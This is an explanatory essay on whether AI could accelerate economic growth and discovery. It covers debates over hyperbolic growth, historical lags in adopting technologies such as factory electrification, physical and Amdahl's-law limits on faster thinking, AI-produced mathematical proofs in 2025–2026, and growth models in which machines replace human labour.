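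The slowdown is a serious problem for any forecast that simply extends the acceleration. Roodman's fitted line puts world output at $500 trillion ten years before the date it reaches infinity, and at $30.7 quadrillion one year before. Those two points imply growth of about 9% a year by 2026, three times the average since 1900. Steady growth fits Hanson's modes more easily, since a mode is by definition a period of steady growth. But his preferred curve also showed growth still rising, towards 11.6% a year.

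### Whether the old data can settle it

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence for Kremer's claim that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the start of farming until the 20th century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Archaeological data that economists had not previously analysed did not clearly show the pattern either. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well as a ten-thousand-year trend does, and a one-off change gives less reason to expect another acceleration.

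A small error is enough to erase the early acceleration. On De Long's figures, population grew by about 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and by 0.061% a year from then to 1500. If the true population in the year 1 was 255 million, one and a half times his figure, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slows instead of speeding up. Christiano pointed out this sensitivity in his reply to Garfinkel and thought the real errors could easily be larger.

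The hunting mode has a similar problem. TerraDaily's *New research shows same growth rate for farming non farming prehistoric people* reports a study of radiocarbon dates in which population grew by about 0.04% a year for thousands of years, whether or not people farmed. At that rate, population doubles about every 1,700 years, compared with 224,000 years in Hanson's hunting mode. Both figures could be right, because growth of 0.04% a year cannot have lasted for two million years, and Hanson's figure is an average that includes long periods we know almost nothing about. But if hunters sometimes grew in number as fast as farmers, farming alone does not explain the first big speed-up. Christiano doubted that radiocarbon dates can track growth reliably while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind.

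He also defended continuous acceleration because Hanson's modes need more adjustable numbers and fit badly after 1500, where the data are better. He argued that if the early figures are worthless, they are no more evidence against continuous acceleration than for it, and the belief in separate revolutions would then rest largely on historians' impressions. Garfinkel gave those impressions more weight. He found it plausible that each kind of economy had its own range of growth rates, because foragers could not accumulate property as settled farmers could, and farming societies lacked fossil fuels, mass education and organised research.

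Roodman agreed with much of Christiano's case but thought the debate lacked a clear standard for judging whether one model fits the data better than another. Anyone can draw a curve through the data and attribute the gaps to error. To make the curve testable, he argued, a researcher must also specify how the errors behave, for example that they average zero and that one error does not help to predict the next. If a curve levels off in 1950 while population keeps rising, all the later errors have the same sign, so the curve fails the test. A model of growth must also allow a shock in one decade to affect later decades.

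Roodman also thought that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Garfinkel asked whether growth rises in strict proportion to output, which is the case B = 1, but any B above 0 produces acceleration without limit. This is correct, so rejecting Kremer's version does not rule out Roodman's. But Roodman conceded that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may offer no more insight than informal argument. He was also open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, because of how his own model had failed on the 19th century.

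In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky argued that there would still be a good chance of explosive growth this century even if growth came in distinct episodes, as in Hanson's modes, rather than following Roodman's curve. He admitted that there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow any pattern in their timing or speed. His argument weakens the assumption that growth must stay near 3% because it has been there for a few generations. It gives much less support to any particular forecast, because it depends on another transition happening, and the record contains only two in output.

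The best-supported fact in the record is that the world economy went from doubling over many centuries to doubling in about 20 years. No plausible error in the ancient population figures could account for so large a change. Its cause is much harder to infer from a single series of totals. Hanson noticed that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double, and he suggested "only weakly" that networks of specialists drove the industrial growth mode. He based his argument that machine intelligence would be the likely cause of the next mode on the large share of income that goes to human labour, which the long-run series does not measure.

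A new change in growth would also be slow to show up in world output. Christiano gives the example of an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. When it makes up 0.1% of the total, it adds about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth, far too little to notice among ordinary booms and recessions. If it doubles every year and a half, it reaches 10% of the total about a decade later, and by then it adds about five points. Anyone looking for early signs would have to follow individual technologies while they were still a tiny part of the economy.

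## How long past technologies took to change economies

A new technology usually takes decades after its invention to show up in growth figures. Dating four events separately helps show where the time goes: the invention, the first practical use, general use, and the rise in productivity (more output from the same labour and capital). The electrification of American factories is the classic case.

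### Forty years to electrify a factory

| Stage | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1831 | Michael Faraday makes a current flow by moving a magnet through a coil of wire |
| First use | 1879–1881 | Light bulbs become available, and generating stations open in New York and London |
| General use | about 1920 | Electric motors supply half the power that drives factory machines |
| Productivity gain | 1919–1929 | Productivity in American manufacturing grows by about 6% a year |

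In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of electrification to explain why measured productivity growth was disappointingly slow while computers were spreading. He wrote that an observer in 1900 could have found dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, and they took about two more decades to reach half. According to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), electricity provided 80% of manufacturing power by 1930.

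David traced the delay to factories designed around steam. One huge engine drove a whole production line through shafts and belts that all ran at the same speed. Builders therefore stacked the floors around the engine and placed each machine where the belts could reach it, according to History News Network's retelling of David's account. Owners who replaced the steam engine with electric power but kept the shafts, belts and tall building gained almost nothing measurable.

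The gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own small motor. Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, explains that without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and managers could place machines in the order in which materials moved through them. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole shift to between 1880 and 1930. He considers the energy that motors saved less important than the extra output factories got from the same workers and equipment.

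The productivity figures fit this story. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, by David and his fellow economic historian Gavin Wright, estimates that productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for more than a quarter of a century, then by an average of 6% a year from 1919 to 1929. At those rates, productivity rose by almost 80% in the ten fast years, compared with less than 30% in 25 slow ones.

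The surge came some forty years after the first power stations, but its timing is better established than the claim that motors caused it. The original returns of the Census of Manufactures no longer exist, so researchers have had little data on individual plants. David and Wright themselves declined to attribute the 1920s surge to technology alone. Some skeptics have also argued that electrification and computerisation have little in common, but *Understanding digital technology's evolution* disputes this with further evidence.

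### Arrival and use across countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied a great deal between technologies and countries, and newer technologies were adopted sooner after their invention than older ones. *How do new technologies diffuse* later extended the study to 31 technologies in 139 countries, including more recent digital and energy technologies, and found an average lag of 41 years.

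Comin and another economist, Martí Mestieri, explain how to measure such lags in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022). If we plot the use of a technology against time, the curves for different countries have roughly the same shape. A country's curve lies further to the right if it got the technology later, and lower if it uses the technology less intensively once it has arrived. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) reports an average lag of 130 years for the spindles of 1779 and 110 years for the ships of 1788.

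Over two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed in how soon they got new technologies but widened in how intensively they used them. In the larger sample, developing economies use technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones. A technology can therefore reach almost every country quickly and still change little in most of them.

The 45-year average and David's forty years measure different delays, so one does not confirm the other. Comin and Hobijn measured how long a technology takes to reach a country, and most of their 166 countries are far from where it was invented. In David's case, the United States had power stations almost as soon as any country did, but its factories took four decades to benefit. A country that gets a technology late may experience both delays.

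The most important finding for AI is that newer technologies spread sooner. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries converged three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on earlier ones. Selection may account for part of this, because researchers study technologies that have already become important, which leaves out recent inventions that are still spreading slowly. Even so, the finding is a reason not to treat forty years as a constant.

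### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts searched 38 technological trends for rare leaps that averages can hide, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results. The group defines a discontinuity as an event that puts some measure at least ten years ahead of its earlier trend. Grace calls a discontinuity large if it is worth more than a hundred years of progress, and robust if it clearly lies outside any plausible continuation of the trend. For example, the tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. At the old pace, the extra 49.5 metres would have taken about 43,000 years.

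Grace counted ten large, robust discontinuities. They include the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile, and a superconductor that works at unusually high temperatures. About a third of the trends studied contained at least one discontinuity. That share is at best an upper bound for technology in general, because AI Impacts (2015) picked trends that seemed likely to contain them.

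Four of the ten events were records for crossing the Atlantic, and the 1919 flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying farther since 1903, but they could not take the transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. AI could produce a similar jump. A steadily improving system might replace nobody while it can do only 90% of a job, then replace many people soon after it can do all of it.

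Most of the jumps did not transform an economy, however. Discontinuities were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship. Trends in these features had about two large discontinuities each, compared with 0.3 for all other measures. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful per kilogram as earlier explosives, but not clearly cheaper for the same effect. The group found no robust discontinuity from penicillin or the printing press, though both had large effects.

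Changes in the rate of progress may matter more than discontinuities. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

Her account of the *Great Eastern* is also relevant to hyperbolic growth. The size of British warships had been growing roughly hyperbolically, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years ahead of its time instead of about 400. Shipbuilders then took about forty years to launch a larger ship.

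### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the history of technology diffusion to AI. They compare AI's eventual importance to that of the industrial revolution, but expect its transformative effects to be "slow (on the timescale of decades)" (quoted in Second Thoughts, *Lab vs. Life*). According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, they think these effects are limited by how fast people, organisations and institutions change.

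Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes four stages of technological change, using software as the example. First, researchers improve the models. Companies then turn them into products, such as agents that write code, and early adopters experiment with those products. Finally, organisations rebuild themselves around what the products make possible, as factory owners did with unit drive. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software.

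Narayanan and Kapoor divide a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product for which someone is accountable. Narayanan guesses that writing code was only about a third of the job. If so, eliminating the time spent on it would make the whole job 1.5 times as fast. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) predicts that better models alone will not automate the deciding and delivering. But the experience behind this forecast comes from systems that mainly speed up coding, so it is weak evidence about a system that could also judge what a customer needs.

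The thesis's own defenders acknowledge two limits on it. Narayanan now says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through AI systems that build their own successors. He still argues that no event in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in the newsletter that grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, point out that an attacker using AI does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Some dangers could therefore grow quickly even if economic output grows slowly.

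### Software that is already there

One objection is that AI does not have to wait for anything like power lines. A factory owner in 1890 needed a supply of current, motors, and eventually a new building, whereas an office worker can use AI with an account on a computer they already have. One reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argued that it underestimates how quickly AI is spreading, because the revenue of AI companies has grown at some of the fastest rates ever. The reader conceded that revenue is an imperfect measure, since some people pay for products they hardly use.

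Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that instant access does not bring instant integration. The cross-country evidence supports them, because new technologies reached countries faster over two centuries while intensive use remained very uneven. But part of the delay in electrification came from building power stations and wiring, and much of the equivalent network for AI at its present scale already exists. Forty years is therefore probably too long an estimate for AI, even if the rest of the comparison holds.

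### Technology that helps with its own adoption

The more fundamental objection to comparing AI with past technologies is that AI systems might do some of the adapting themselves. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI system could, to some extent, redesign a factory, retrain its workers and write a manual.

Narayanan names four barriers that he expects to fall only gradually: unreliable models, the work of connecting AI to existing systems, unwritten professional knowledge, and regulation. AI could help least with regulation, because people have to agree to change the rules. Connecting systems is largely software work, which coding agents already speed up. Unwritten knowledge is in between, because AI can interview experts and watch them work, but only if they cooperate.

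Narayanan's team tested models released by three leading companies over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. This helps explain why firms hesitate to use them. A system that fails on 30% of tasks is still useful if it always succeeds on the same 70%, but if it fails at random, someone has to check everything it does. Yet reliability is partly a property of the models, so laboratories could remove much of this barrier themselves. That would weaken his claim that the remaining obstacles lie outside the laboratory.

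New companies could also avoid the slow changes that old ones have to make by organising their work around AI from the start, perhaps with AI systems making most of the decisions. *AI as Normal Technology* assumes that people will stay in control. Narayanan calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian" and wants policy to prevent it. His objection is a reason to forbid such companies, but people might still found them.

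The historical record cannot settle this disagreement, because people did the adapting in every past case. How much AI could shorten the delay depends on how much of it is taken up by thinking. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the forty-year delay in electrification was thinking, such as designing layouts, working out new routines and teaching them, and the other half was construction, finance and waiting for old plants to wear out. If machines did the thinking ten times as fast, the delay would shrink to 22 years. If thinking made up only a quarter of the delay, the same speedup would shrink it to 31 years.

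Even the physical part of the lag could shrink. Owners had little reason to demolish a sound building as long as switching to electricity gained them almost nothing. If converting a firm to AI doubled its output within a year, its competitors would scrap old equipment much sooner. Historical lags are therefore most useful for forecasting AI that, like past technologies, helps people with part of their work. They are much weaker evidence about AI that can replace the people who reorganise the work.

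Scientific research may be where we first find out which kind of AI we have, because a laboratory can use a new idea long before the rest of the economy reorganises around it. But faster thinking does not remove every delay in research. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

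## How far faster thinking can speed up discovery

A research project consists partly of thinking and partly of waiting for cells to grow, parts to arrive, or patients to get better or worse. Thinking could become much faster before reaching physical limits, but those limits leave much less room to shorten the waiting.

### Physical limits

*There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) reviews how fast computation could become. Electronic and optical devices can switch in about a trillionth of a second. A computer made of single molecules could switch up to about 10^15 times a second. Above that rate, each switch needs more energy than it takes to break the molecules' bonds, so the machine starts to break up. Sandberg estimated that the computers of 2018 were about 100,000 times slower than this limit.

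The most basic limit comes from quantum mechanics. A system with average energy E needs a time of at least

πħ/(2E)

to change into a clearly different state, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 10^-34 joule-seconds. By Einstein's E = mc², one kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. A computer running at that speed would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang, so in practice chemistry will stop engineers long before quantum mechanics does.

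The speed of communication is already close to its physical limit. Light travels about a foot in a nanosecond, so a computer whose parts must exchange signals every nanosecond cannot be much larger than that. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of the speed of light in a vacuum, so they could become at most 1.4 times faster. A question sent by fibre to the far side of the world and answered immediately takes about 0.19 seconds. That would feel like three minutes to a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, and like two days to one that thinks a million times faster. Fibres can still carry more data at once, but this will not shorten the delay.

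Large moving parts are slower still. Suppose a part has length L, signals reach it at speed v, and K measures how sluggishly it responds. A processor that runs f cycles a second then has to wait

f × L × (2/v + K)

cycles for the result of a command. (Sandberg's printed formula divides by f, which must be a slip, because a faster processor gets through more cycles while it waits.) A robot arm that takes half a second to move keeps a two-gigahertz processor waiting for a billion cycles. Smaller parts respond sooner, so very fast minds would get more out of tiny laboratories than out of large ones. Fast sensors have their own problem. The shorter each measurement, the less light it collects, until noise drowns the signal.

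Some delays are inherent in a problem because some steps can't start until others finish. One processor needs 1,023 additions to sum 1,024 numbers. Enough processors working together can add all the pairs at once, then all the pairs of results, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. More processors can't reduce the number of rounds, because each round needs the results of the one before. Sandberg calls the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path. In some problems, such as calculating how three bodies move under one another's gravity, almost the whole calculation is one long chain.

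### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law applies the same reasoning to a whole project. If thinking takes a fraction f of the project's time and becomes n times faster, it then takes f/n of the original time. The rest still takes 1 − f, so the whole project takes (1 − f) + f/n of its original time.

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 80 spent thinking and 20 on experiments. Thinking a thousand times faster would reduce the 80 weeks to about 13 hours. The project would then take 20.08 weeks, making it 4.98 times as fast. Thinking a million times faster would save only about 13 more hours. Halving the experiment time instead would nearly double the project's speed, to 9.9 times the original.

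The 20 weeks of experiments, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed, are the number of rounds that must happen in sequence multiplied by the length of each round. A better thinker might be able to reduce either number. The main disagreement about thinking machines and science is over how far it could do so.

### Experiments in calendar time

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and wrote that "not much" would happen the next day. He was attacking a scenario in which such an AI learns to design proteins within hours, orders them from laboratories by email, and has the makings of advanced nanotechnology two days later. He used "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems like these.

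Kelly argued that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and no amount of intelligence speeds up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Fast simulations help less than they seem to, because researchers still have to test them against real cells, which cannot be sped up. Kelly did expect AI to accelerate science significantly, but not to produce instant results.

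The protein step in the scenario looks less absurd now that AlphaFold, an AI system whose creators won a Nobel Prize for it, can predict the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades, so it also supports Kelly's point about data.

A reply, *Think Twice* (2013), proposes four ways to reduce the calendar time that experiments take: run them faster, run them more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. Its best example is a robot that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. It also suggests shrinking experiments, for instance by dropping a grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of weights from the Tower of Pisa.

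The reply cites the Second World War as evidence that the pace of research is not fixed. It credits those six years with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, and guesses that innovation ran three to four times as fast as before the war. The list gives the war too much credit, since Britain already had working radar stations when it began. The reply also names military spending as one cause, and that money paid for factories and test sites as well as thinking. Still, scientists did far more in six years than they would have done in peacetime, even though metals and explosives behaved as they always had. A factor of three or four is also about what we would expect from Amdahl's law if a good part of the work could not be sped up.

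The fourth route, choosing better experiments, could matter most, but the reply gives the least evidence for it. The reply suggests that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. It supports this with inventions that came late, such as the microscope, which was invented long after people first had lenses, at least 2,700 years ago. Such cases show that a missing idea can delay progress for centuries, but not how many experiments a better mind would save when people are already looking for the answer, as they usually are in modern cancer research.

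How much each route helps depends on what a test consists of in each field.

| Field | What a test consists of | Routes that help most | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Checking a chain of logic | All four | People's understanding of the result |
| Software | Running the program | Faster and parallel tests | Finding out what users need |
| Chemistry | A reaction, often on a tiny sample | Parallel tests and better choices | Reactions that take days |
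| Drug development | Cells, then animals, then patients | Better choice of what to test | Diseases that develop over years |
| Particle physics | Collisions in an accelerator | Better use of existing data | Building a larger accelerator |

Research on AI itself is mostly software, but its largest experiments occupy scarce computers for long periods. Drug developers can test many patients in parallel, but following a thousand patients for one year doesn't show what a drug does in the tenth year. Choosing better drugs to test can still shorten clinical trials, because the number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so researchers can detect the benefit of a drug that works twice as well with about a quarter as many patients.

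### Amodei's estimate for biology

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, took a position between instant transformation and Kelly's calendar. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but he has also worked as a biologist. He asked what would happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defined as millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

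He suggested asking how much extra intelligence adds when other things are scarce, as an economist might ask what another pilot adds to an air force that has run out of planes. The first limits he lists are the speed of the outside world and the lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are also too complex or chaotic to predict. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only ten days. The remaining limits are the laws of physics and human constraints such as laws and habits.

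Amodei expected most of these limits to loosen with time, because intelligence can find ways around them. For instance, an AI might develop a cell test that replaces a slow animal experiment. Some readers thought he should have gone further, because nobody knows which limits could be overcome by putting far more intellectual work into a problem than civilisation ever has.

Dario Amodei guessed that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a speedup of about ten times. He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. Many of these could have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A small number of people make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests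 that skill matters more than luck or long experiments.

Amdahl's law makes it hard to speed up a single project tenfold. Even if thinking became a hundred times faster, it would have to make up 91% of the project's time, and Kelly thought it might be a small part of science. Amodei's estimate rests instead on his belief that most of the important discoveries do not depend on one another, so millions of copies of an AI could pursue many of them at once. The field would then make ten times as many discoveries a year, even if each took nearly as long as before.

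Amodei was open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very skeptical of a hundred years in one, although the average rate is about the same. These views are consistent because he had in mind a minimum delay rather than a maximum rate. Experiments take time, and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times, but once that delay has passed, a great many results could arrive together.

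Amodei also argued that clinical trials take so long largely because they have to measure small benefits, such as the few extra months of life from the average cancer drug. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thought that about a year could become normal for drugs that work very well. This is the weakest part of the estimate. A vaccine given during a pandemic shows its effect within months because so many people are catching the disease, but a drug against ageing, which he also hoped for, would take decades to show its effect.

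The five to ten years begin when powerful AI exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. If it did, the period would end between 2031 and 2036, so it is too early to test the forecast against progress in biology.

### Mathematics as the easiest case

Faster thinking has sped up discovery first in mathematics, as expected, because mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments with cells or colliders.

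In May 2025, mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 and matched them on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). That October, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing solutions in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

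On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written largely by a model it had not released. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed full solutions to 63% of these problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and the paper very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000.

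That average leaves out the failures. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published results on about 9% of them. If each failure used as much computing as each success, the average rises to about 32 hours per published result. The most celebrated result also fell outside the standard procedure and probably took much longer. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the important zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model's paper proves only that none has a real part above 7/8, but nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width.

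Checking the manuscripts has taken much longer than producing them. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that more than half of the results still lacked a Lean proof in late November. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most results to be correct or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

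Even with a Lean proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained when OpenAI released ten results in August. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, took 88 hours for a model to find and another 17 to formalise and check. But a month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thought the Lean version did solve the problem. OpenAI said that its models might have found two different proofs.

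### Six weeks for the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles, that several independent programs accept the proof, and that the code proves exactly the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted.

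HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that serious work on the Riemann hypothesis began on 6 October and led to a proof of a generalised version on 16 November, about six weeks later. Two of the checking programs took about 3 minutes and 28 minutes. But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Even if Claude had found the proof in one second, the prize could have come only about six weeks sooner.

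A prize is a poor measure of usefulness, since anyone can rely on a theorem as soon as it has been checked. The time people need to understand a proof is a more serious delay. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Mathematicians valued the problem partly because they expected a proof to require new ideas that they could use elsewhere. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains such ideas. But Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by mid-October experts had worked through the earlier, weaker result about the zeta function.

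These results came sooner than almost anyone expected. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The results are strong evidence that machines can do difficult thinking quickly, and that computers can take over checking proofs, a slow step that experts used to do by hand. Amodei predicted this kind of way around a limit. But the results are little guide to the work on cells and colliders that Kelly described, because a proof needs no data from the outside world. Skill in mathematics also doesn't guarantee skill in other fields. Kelly (2017) criticised picturing intelligence as a single ladder, on which a mind that passes us in one respect has passed us in all of them.

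Machines may not need to wait for people to understand a result before building on it. Four other papers in OpenAI's October release cite the new result about the zeta function, so the model was using its own discovery before the company had published it. This saves time, but it also lets mistakes spread. The sign error in October was in one paper, and OpenAI had to withdraw two more that depended on that paper. Another manuscript in the release claims to settle whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, a question open for decades. Its proof relies on two other results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either result when Leech and his co-authors wrote about it four days later.

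## Economic models of machines that replace human labour

A discovery raises output only when combined with the other things production needs, mainly workers and capital (buildings, tools, vehicles and computers). Growth models describe how these inputs combine and how each grows. Economists have used such models to work out what would happen if machines could do people's work, and most of these models start from the same two equations.

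### Ideas, workers and capital

The first equation describes production:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α).

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. With α at about 0.3, a standard value, 1% more capital raises output by about 0.3%, and 1% more labour raises it by about 0.7%. Doubling both doubles output, because the economy could build a second copy of every factory and staff it. The economist Paul Romer pointed out that technology differs from capital and labour because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Every engineer can use the chain rule of calculus at the same time, whereas only so many can work in one building. An economy that doubles its workers, its capital and its technology therefore more than doubles its output.

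The second equation, the idea production function, describes where technology comes from:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−φ),

where R is research effort and θ, λ and φ are constants. If φ is above zero, each advance makes the next one harder. The evidence for this is fairly strong. Davidson notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years, while income per head in the leading economies has kept growing at the same modest rate. The ratio λ/φ measures the returns to research, and the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues put it at about 0.32 for the United States. On that figure, research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to keep technology improving by 1% a year. A single doubling of research effort leaves technology about 25% higher than it would otherwise have been, with no lasting effect on its growth rate.

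Whether growth speeds up depends on how strongly extra output feeds back into further production. Some inputs are accumulable, meaning people can increase them by investing output. Suppose that doubling all these inputs multiplies output by 2^d, and that doubling research effort eventually multiplies it by 2^r through better technology, where r is the returns to research. If output doubles and people keep investing the same shares of it, the accumulable inputs and research effort eventually double too, which multiplies output by 2^(r + d). When r + d is greater than 1, each doubling of output leads to more than another doubling, so growth accelerates. When it is less than 1, the effect fades. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) prove this condition in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They use Bloom's value of 0.32 for r, so d must be above 0.68 for growth to accelerate.

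| Period | Accumulable inputs | d | r + d | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | Capital and people, but not land | 0.8 | 1.12 | Growth accelerates |
| Since about 1880 | Capital | 0.3 | 0.62 | Growth depends on population |
| With machine labour | Capital, including machine workers | 1 | 1.32 | Growth accelerates |

Labour rose with output until birth rates fell, which Davidson dates to about 1880. The 0.8 in the first row is illustrative and assumes that land contributes a fifth of output. The modern value of r may not suit an ancient economy. The explanation also relies on the disputed long-run output series. Some economists put more weight on institutions, such as secure property rights, than on the number of people having ideas.

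The second row has its own consequence. If labour grows at a rate n, steady growth g has to satisfy

g = 0.32g + 0.3g + 0.7n,

which gives growth of about 1.8 times n. Population cannot grow by more than a few percent a year, so neither can output for long. And as population growth slows, so does economic growth. Davidson therefore considers stagnation this century highly plausible too, if machines do not take over the work.

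### When workers become a kind of capital

The simplest model of machine labour leaves new ideas out. If machines can do all the work, a machine worker is one more piece of capital, and twice the capital produces twice the output:

Y = a × K,

where a is the yearly output from each unit of capital. If the economy invests a share s of its output, and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, capital grows by sY − δK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

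g = s × a − δ.

Once machines have replaced all workers, growth depends heavily on a, the amount that a dollar's worth of machines can produce in a year. If an economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year, and has capital worth two and a half years of output, then a is 0.4. The economy grows at 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, which is no faster than growth has been since 1900. If a is instead 1.5, the economy grows 25% a year and output doubles about every three years.

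Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a, the yearly output per dollar of capital, from the price of computing. They assume a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the chips for each machine worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. Including the ordinary capital that such workers would need, a is about 1.5. An economy that invested 20% of its output would then grow by 30% a year before accounting for wear. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, growth falls to about 6%.

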